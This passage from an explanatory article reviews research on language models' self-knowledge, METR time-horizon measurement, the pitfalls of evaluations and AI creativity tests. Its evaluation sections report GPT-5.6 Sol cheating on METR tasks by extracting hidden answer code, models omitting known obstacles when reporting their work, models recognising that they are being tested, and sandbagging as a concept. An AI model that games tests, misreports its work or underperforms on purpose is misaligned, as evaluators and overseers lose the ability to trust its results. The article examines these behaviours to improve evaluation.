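| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5's 76% and 38% are not quite comparable, because the first covers the 1,340 scored facts and the second covers all 2,226. The researchers' breakdown by date implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the scored facts. The 76% also includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 either knew a fact or picked at random, the share it knew, k, would satisfy:

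k + 0.27 × (1 − k) = 0.76

This gives k = 0.67. On these assumptions, GPT-5 knew about 67% of the facts and claimed to know 45%, so the understatement is smaller than in the headline figures but still large. The same calculation implies that it knew nearly half of the facts it denied knowing.

That calculation assumes that a model either knows an answer or doesn't, but a model may be fairly sure of one. If it says "I know" only when it is at least 90% certain, it will deny knowing facts of which it is 75% certain, and if it is well calibrated, it will get three quarters of those right. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know something, which is consistent with such a threshold. When it says "I do not know", it may mean only that it isn't sure enough to claim that it knows.

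GPT-4o's accuracy on the facts it denied knowing was not far above chance, so its denials are a much better sign than GPT-5's that the model doesn't know a fact. Some of the difference in accuracy between claimed and denied facts comes from their dates, because models rightly deny knowing most facts from after their training. When Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period, both models were still more accurate on the facts they claimed to know, GPT-5 by 18 percentage points and GPT-4o by 39.

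The claims also change with the instructions, so a fixed threshold can't fully explain them. When the researchers told GPT-5 to assume that it was the month before each fact and to predict the value, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 may have just been following the prompt, which asked it to answer as it would on that date. But DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46% after the same instruction, which is harder to explain.

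Qian and colleagues offered the models only a choice between knowing and not knowing a fact. Asking for the percentage chance of answering correctly would help to show whether GPT-5 underestimates itself or just uses "know" strictly. If it gave about 75% for the facts it denies knowing but gets right three quarters of the time, its self-knowledge would be good and only its use of "know" would be strict. If it gave 30% for those facts, it would be underestimating itself.

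### How often models guess

Models also differ widely in how often they answer when they lack the information. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a knowledge test from an independent evaluation firm, includes a measure that the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they are not exactly comparable with Google's, but different questions are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

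A model could score 0% by declining every question, so a low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers. Readers therefore need to consider it alongside how many questions the model answers correctly.

The firm's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, the published figures can be used to estimate how two of the leading models answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% unanswered or partly answered. Claude got more answers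 right, but Gemini had the higher net score because it made far fewer errors.

Under this scoring, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, as with the $1 contracts. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) point out in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* that both training and testing often reward models for always producing an answer. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests may lower its threshold for answering without changing how well it can tell what it knows from what it is guessing.

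### Tests that need no stated confidence

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted a method from animal research to study models' confidence without asking them about it. In that research, a monkey can show that it is unsure by skipping a trial. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Each model had answered all the questions beforehand, so Ackerman knew which ones it should have passed to the teammate.

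Ackerman correlated each model's decisions about whether to answer with its earlier results, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the length and subject of the question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model answered exactly the questions it could get right. Many models scored higher above zero than chance would explain, and newer ones tended to do better, but the highest score for any of 17 models on any of four question sets was 0.3. For some models, Ackerman could also see the probabilities they had given to each option. These models' decisions correlated with how uncertain they had been, at up to nearly 0.5. They apparently have some internal signal of certainty but make limited use of it.

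The models also relied on misleading clues. Several handed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often than other questions, although these models were better than average at such questions. A team did better than its stronger member would have alone in only two cases. Both involved Claude Sonnet 3.5, which raised the team's accuracy by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all.

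*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, describes other models that delegated too often, notably Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also passed too often in a version without a teammate, where a model could pass instead of answering. According to the report, a model may have a sound signal of its own certainty and still perform badly because its threshold for answering is too high or too low. Grok 3 showed a significant ability to tell what it knew on all four question sets, even though it declined to answer too often.

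Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, checks whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a multiple-choice question it has already answered, says its answer was wrong without repeating that answer, and asks it to choose again. To change its answer on purpose, the model has to work out what it would have said. In comparison trials, Ackerman instead tells the model that its first answer was lost in transmission.

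Many models changed their answers more often after the criticism, but at best only about half as often as they should have. They might have done so through a simpler strategy, such as answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out the simpler strategies on both question sets for only three models, all from OpenAI. The pattern of successes was different in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether one can answer seems to be a separate skill from knowing what one will answer.

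### How the same model can claim too much and too little

GPT-5 denies knowing things it gets right, while the closely related GPT-5.1 overestimates its success at programming. These findings are compatible because a single set of estimates can produce both errors, as the ten tasks in the first example show. Suppose a user asks the model which of the tasks it can solve, and it says yes only when its forecast is above 0.95. It will say no to all ten and then solve five. Its answers therefore greatly understate its ability, even though its forecasts overstate its success rate by 25 points.

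The accuracy of models' claims about their knowledge also varies by subject. Llama-3.3-70B gave correct share prices far more often than it claimed to know them. On economic statistics such as inflation, it claimed to know 53% of the values but got 32% right. This fits Li's suggestion that models answer questions about what they know based on how likely a thing is to be known, since newspapers quote inflation figures constantly but rarely repeat old closing prices. For Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, the models' claims came much closer to their results.

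Models tend to predict more refusals than they make. Ezra and colleagues showed models about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some that models are supposed to refuse, and asked whether they would answer each one. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would not answer and then answering. A user who relied on these predictions would have missed answers that the models would have given.

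To estimate its score on a capability index, a model has to place itself among other models. If it knows only old index scores, it may place itself too low, as Variengien found. The same model may still be too optimistic about solving a particular programming problem, which is a fixed task and requires no such comparison. It would therefore be a mistake to correct all of a model's self-reports in the same direction.

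### Training models to assess themselves

The results so far mostly concern models as their developers released them. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters to read a problem and decide whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. Without this training, small models tend to attempt every problem. Two of the Qwen models chose to solve all 722 problems in a programming test themselves, but their single attempts succeeded 56% and 68% of the time.

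The researchers had each model try every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question, which is easier to guess, if at least three were. They then compared several ways of training the models on these results. In the simplest, the model learned to give only the correct decision. In another, which used reinforcement learning, it wrote a short explanation and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision was correct and −1 if it wasn't.

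Training a model to assess itself can change the ability that it is assessing, because the same network does both jobs. The researchers therefore measured afresh what each trained model could solve. They scored decisions by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the problems a model should attempt and those it should hand over. A perfect score is 1. The results for mathematics were as follows, with the share of the original problem-solving ability that each model kept in brackets:

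| Model | Before training | Trained on labels | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 (11%) | 0.80 (99%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 (13%) | 0.80 (101%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 (89%) | 0.77 (101%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 (84%) | 0.75 (101%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 (2%) | 0.89 (102%) |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 (3%) | 0.89 (101%) |

Training on labels nearly destroyed four of the six models' ability to do mathematics. In one closely tracked case, the model's decisions increasingly matched its original abilities while its actual ability declined. A tester who had not measured its ability again would have recorded an improvement in self-knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised every model's score and left its ability intact. This method includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but adding a similar penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not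 make it work as well.

The gains on science questions were smaller, with final scores between 0.57 and 0.69. In the Qwen family, scores after reinforcement learning fell as the models grew, from 0.80 to 0.75 in mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.57 in science. This decline may not mean that larger models are harder to train, because they fail fewer problems and so have fewer failures to learn from. Still, it would be risky to assume that the method works equally well on the strongest models.

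The trained models also distinguished between easy and hard problems within a subject. On a new set of mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose to solve 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. To test whether two of the Qwen models had learned only which problems are hard for any model, Yang and colleagues compared them with OLMoE, a model from another family. On programming problems, the Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success rates at between 0.22 and 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate on each problem. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after controlling for the Qwen models' own, was below 0.1.

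This is some evidence of knowledge specific to the model, though OLMoE is a fairly weak comparison. A closer relative of the Qwen models might have predicted their success better. The skill is useful either way. Letting the smallest model pass problems to a much larger one raised the pair's accuracy from 60% to 73%, compared with 65% when the same number of problems were passed on at random.

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers took the later estimates from the models' activations instead of asking the models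 to write a number.

The trained estimates often followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues define a model's consistency on a question with M options as:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each option. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01.

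On medical questions, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high estimates to many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.84 with consistency and at 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered different branches of medicine from those in training. When the models trained on arithmetic answered questions from medicine and other sciences, their confidence also followed consistency.

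Yax and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model two skills. Early on, it learns to judge how settled its own answer is, which works on any subject. Later, it learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, which an outsider could also learn from its results. This knowledge doesn't extend far beyond those kinds of question. The researchers tested only models of modest size answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the balance between the two skills may be different in larger models.

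The consistency of a model's answers is a sensible guide to their correctness, since a competent model usually settles on the right answer. But a model that firmly holds a false belief will answer just as consistently as one that holds a true belief, and it may be unable to tell the difference by introspection. This would also apply to its beliefs about itself.

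## How abilities are measured without asking the model

An evaluator can measure a model's abilities by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. This can reveal that the model is wrong about its abilities even if it gives the same answer every time it is asked. The count depends on the choice of tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the standard for success, so readers need to know these conditions to interpret the score.

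METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its test conditions in detail. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

Whether a model can program is too vague a question to test, so METR measures how long a task the model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

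METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR keeps some tasks private and tests open models only through hosting companies that store none of the data, because a later model might otherwise learn the answers in training.

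METR measures how hard a task is by paying professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

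METR runs each model in an agent program, which lets it open files and run commands. The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, retries or training to bring out a model's best performance. METR chooses an agent program using a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as commands in a format the program cannot read. It then scores the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, because a set-up tuned on the test tasks might work well only on those.

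METR runs the model six times on each task, with limits on time and tokens. It scores the finished work rather than relying on the model's account of it, which is a sensible precaution. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

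METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives sigmoid(0), which is 0.5.

By 2026 the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used harder tasks for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

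Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability. The curve makes it possible to estimate how much difference a higher bar would make. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones. If that ratio also held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the formula would give these values:

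| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 135 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve further than the data justify. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows why "27 hours" can impress some readers and not others. A programmer who can quickly test the output may find a model that succeeds half the time very useful, but a company that lets a model send payments unsupervised needs a success rate much closer to the one in the last row.

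### How uncertain the horizons are

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to more than 21 hours. METR (2026) then expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Unless a suite includes tasks that the model fails, the results do not show where its horizon lies.

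The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. If those times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

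The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. The trend is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

### Why the number of attempts matters

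If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single try. Its chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, slightly more than 50% in 35, and 87% in 100. "I can't solve this problem" may therefore be a fair prediction about one reply but a bad one about an overnight run of many attempts.

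The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. A proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among a hundred attempts, and a test suite can often do the same for code. Without a check, a user who picks an answer at random still has a 2% chance of getting a right one. An imperfect check helps only partly. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then from 100 attempts it will accept, on average, 2 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers will be right.

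The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A 2% average over many problems could mean that the model always solves 2% of them and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts would not solve more problems. METR describes a mixture of the two patterns for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks, rather than on about two thirds.

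### What repeated failure can rule out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 independent attempts at a problem and it fails them all. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all 20 attempts 67% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 100. Ruling out a rate above 2% at the same confidence level would take 149 attempts with no successes. After n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

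METR's six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of tasks, but too few to estimate a model's success rate on any one task precisely. If a model fails all six runs, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 39% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

These limits apply only to the set-up tested. If the evaluator forgot to give the model a calculator, a thousand failures would show that its success rate is very low without one, but not what it could do with one. A single verified success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, though not how often. A model's claim that it cannot do a task is therefore much harder to support than a claim that it can.

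### How evaluations go wrong

A test can overstate a model's ability if the answers have leaked into its training data, as Burnell suspected with the Alternate Uses Task. Private tasks reduce this risk, but developers can still train a model on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon significantly. Most of these were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning exercises, which developers have commercial reasons to train for anyway. A model trained this way has improved at such exercises, but its score will exaggerate how good it is at other work.

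A model can also get a high score by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

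A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks properly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the evaluator leaves out those three tasks. Cheating by extracting an answer key takes some ability, but not the ability being tested. METR, an outside evaluator, had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, so outside evaluators are not always fully independent of the developer.

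Some errors make a model look worse than it is. When METR revised its tasks, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or cheating was too easy. A model may fail a task with confusing instructions even though it has the skill. Weak elicitation, meaning a test setup that doesn't bring out a model's full ability, has the same effect. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower, and GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from about nine minutes to six. The difference nearly disappeared on the revised tasks, so the testing software was a minor problem in this case. Taking away a model's tools or limiting it to one short reply could lower its scores far more.

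The most serious problem with time horizons is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic and cites differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR's 2025 paper reported that AI models performed much worse on "messier" tasks. METR also warns that its human completion times are typical of a new hire or a freelancer, whereas an employee who already knew the project would be faster.

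OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure the longer horizons. Naam derived them from capability index scores and also adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap must also come from METR's use of people who were new to the project. But the OpenAI figures alone show that a 27-hour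 horizon does not mean a model can do half of a programmer's three-day assignments.

METR's November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Designing a useful experiment is closer to what people mean by innovation than fixing a program is. A long time horizon therefore does not refute a model's claim that it cannot innovate, and creativity tests have to deal with the scoring problem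 directly.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model may behave better when it expects someone to check, but knowing that a question is part of a test doesn't supply the answer. It could still affect how hard the model tries.

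### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This differs from sincere understatement, in which a model says it cannot do a task but does it properly when asked. Old training text or raters' preference for modesty can produce such a statement without affecting the model's work, so an ordinary test will reveal the error. Sandbagging lowers the test result itself, but a low score does not prove sandbagging, because weak elicitation, a confusing task or a real lack of ability would also produce one.

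A modest self-report is not evidence that a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It would be evidence only if sandbagging models made modest statements more often than other models, and ordinary training already makes such statements common. A sandbagging model could just as well describe its abilities accurately or overstate them. It would also need to predict its own performance fairly well to underperform convincingly. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used models' forecasts on programming problems to simulate an attempt to reach a chosen lower score. The models' overconfidence would have made them miss the target by enough to look suspicious. No model in the study tried to underperform, and newer models may predict their own performance better.

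### Using a self-report to plan a test

A self-report can help an evaluator decide what to test. If a model says that it could solve a problem with a Python interpreter, the evaluator can test this by running the model with and without one. A model's explanation of a failure can also help during elicitation. If the model reports a missing file or a command error, the evaluator can check the log before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

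A model's forecasts of its own success can make testing less expensive. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, whereas a model can forecast its success on a thousand tasks in minutes. If its earlier forecasts ranked tasks well, an evaluator could use new ones to find tasks near the limit of the model's ability, where extra runs are most informative. The evaluator should also run some tasks that the model forecasts it will fail. Otherwise, the evaluator would miss any ability that the model wrongly denies having.

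| | Self-report | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The model's statements about itself | The model's work on chosen tasks |
| Typical errors | Outdated text, trained modesty, agreement with the user, poor forecasts | Leaked answers, cheating, weak elicitation, unrepresentative tasks, recognition of the test |
| Cost | Seconds and very little money | Often days or weeks, plus computing and human testers |
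| What it can establish | What the model says under a given prompt, and what may be worth testing | That the model can do a task under stated conditions, and roughly how often; failures only set an upper limit |

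## Creativity tests and models' ratings of their own work

No answer key lists which ideas are original, so creativity researchers either ask people to rate ideas or calculate a stand-in for originality, such as how far apart the meanings of two words are. Psychologists designed both methods to test people, and both can go wrong in new ways when a language model produces the ideas, especially if a language model also rates them.

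### How researchers score creativity

The Alternate Uses Task gives people a common object and a few minutes to list unusual uses for it. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used answers about a shoe and a fork, including painting with the fork and using it as a bridge for ants in an anthill. Trained raters usually score each use from 1 to 5 for originality, based on how uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking and clever it is. Researchers may also count a person's ideas (fluency) and measure how detailed they are (elaboration).

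Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers also use semantic distance. A program represents the meaning of a word or phrase as a list of numbers, which it treats as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. If two arrows are at an angle θ, then:

semantic distance = 1 − cos θ

The semantic distance between "coffee" and "drink" is 0.46, and between "coffee" and "write" it is 0.93. The vectors for "shovel" and the idea of flinging tennis balls for a dog are 68° apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.37, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance of 0.63. Semantic distance is a crude measure of originality. Domanti and colleagues cite research in which it correlated at only 0.20 with human ratings, compared with up to 0.81 for OCSAI, a language model trained on thousands of human ratings of such answers.

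The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible and scores only the average semantic distance between them. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Now More Creative Than the Average Human* (2026) gives an example of a highly creative answer that begins "galaxy, fork, freedom, algae, harmonica". But the test doesn't check whether the words suit any purpose, and *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that random words can therefore score as high as strong language models. A computer can easily pick random words from a dictionary, but people find it hard to choose words at random because one word brings related ones to mind, so the test may still work for them.

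Researchers usually rely on human judges to assess the creativity of stories, designs and business ideas. For example, in an experiment described in Axios' *Study* (2025), people had to invent a toy involving a brick and a fan. Judges could rate such toys for originality and for whether a child could play with them, which covers both parts of the standard definition of creativity.

Even a reliable score on a short test is weak evidence of creativity in real work. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking, which these tests measure, and other measures related to creativity. A correlation of that size means the tests account for about 7% of the variation in those measures among people. The link could be weaker for language models if the tests were in their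 training data.

### People and models on the same tests

*Artificial muses* (Haase and Hanel, 2023), an early comparison, found no overall difference in creativity between people and six chatbots, though 9.4% of the people were more creative than ChatGPT-4, the best of the six.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in early 2025. Each model took the word test 100 times with a prompt that named the test and 100 times with one that didn't. The table gives average percentiles for seven of the models. A percentile of 70 means a model scored higher than 70% of people.

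| Model | Word test, named in the prompt | Word test, not named | Alternate Uses Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 79 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 | 69 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 27 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 23 | 33 | 72 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini did best of all 14 models on the Alternate Uses Task but were among the worst three on the word test, so the two tests can't be measuring a single creative ability. Naming the test raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 percentile points. Results also varied between runs. Across all the models, single runs of the word test ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th, so someone who tried a model once could have formed almost any opinion of it.

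The scores on the Alternate Uses Task are probably too high because they come from OCSAI. Domanti and colleagues found that OCSAI ranked ChatGPT's answers above those of the more creative half of their participants, whereas trained human raters ranked them below.

Haase and colleagues also report that only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human responses. Each "response" is apparently a whole list of ideas with a single score, because the researchers asked for 100 ideas at a time and their results include either 56 or 112 responses for each model, however many ideas it produced. A list's average can be ordinary even if it contains one brilliant idea, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that models almost never have an excellent idea.

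A larger study, led by Karim Jerbi of the Université de Montréal, compared language models with 100,000 people, mainly on the word test. SciTechDaily reports that some models, including GPT-4, beat the average person, but that the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. The gap was wider for the top 10% of people. A model at the 65th percentile, for example, would beat the average person but score below a typical member of the upper half, who is at the 75th percentile.

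The comparison is also between people selected for their high scores and the models' average scores. To compare the best with the best, researchers would have to select each model's best answers too. In the 14-model study, the average scores of Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reached the 82nd percentile, which is higher than the Montreal result suggests. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

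Results for fiction are similar. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories from WritingPrompts, an online forum where anyone can post fiction, and had five models write another 100. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from rated the human ones 3.16 out of 5 for creativity on average and the AI ones 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the AI stories as more elaborate and more authentic. The human writers were mostly amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the models would compare with professional novelists.

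AI's measured advantage in creativity may also be smaller when researchers pool many experiments, according to PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation*. Ideas can also be original but worthless. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini проиграли обычным людям в главном*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did worse than ordinary people at producing ideas that others would pay for.

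Newer models have replaced nearly all of those named in these comparisons, but they may not score higher on every test. GPT-4 reached about the 83rd percentile on the word test in 2023, while GPT-4o reached the 43rd in 2025.

### Similar ideas from different chatbots

Researchers measure variety separately because ratings of single ideas don't show whether a chatbot gives many people the same idea. If a hundred people ask for a slogan and all receive the same good one, each copy may earn a high rating, but at most one can be new.

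In the experiment with the brick and the fan, participants came up with ideas using ChatGPT, on their own, or on their own with web searches. Axios reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users "shared overlapping concepts", and that chatbots produce a narrower range of ideas than a group of people does. A model that draws all its answers from one probability distribution will repeat itself more often than a hundred people with different memories will repeat each other.

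In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, summarised by Neuroscience News, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standardised creativity tests to many people and many language models. They wanted to find out whether the narrow range of answers came from particular models or from language models in general. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, people who use different chatbots will probably get very similar results, so changing to another one doesn't help much. The researchers tested only verbal tasks, so the pattern may be different for images or engineering designs.

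Counting different words is a poor way of measuring variety, because a model can express one idea in many ways. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, therefore draw ten possible next steps from a model, group those that mean the same thing and calculate:

semantic entropy = −Σ P ln P

P is the probability of each group. The entropy is 0 if all ten steps mean the same thing, ln 2 (0.69) if they form two equally likely groups, and ln 10 (2.30) if they are ten different, equally likely ideas. On 50 practical problems, this measure matched people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas better than four simpler measures did.

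Tan and colleagues found that variety did not steadily increase in larger or newer models in the Llama and Vicuna families. They suggest that developers' focus on correct answers may narrow what a model produces. All these models are now old, and variety isn't always an advantage, since ten different ideas may all be bad. Still, a model that scores higher on other tests may not offer its users a wider choice.

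### A study of chatbots' creative self-image

*Peeping at creAItivity through a keyhole*, a preprint from July 2025, compared chatbots' statements about their own creativity with what they produced. The researchers tested paid versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Claude (3.5 Sonnet) and a free version of Gemini (1.5 Flash), all now superseded. They describe the study as exploratory.

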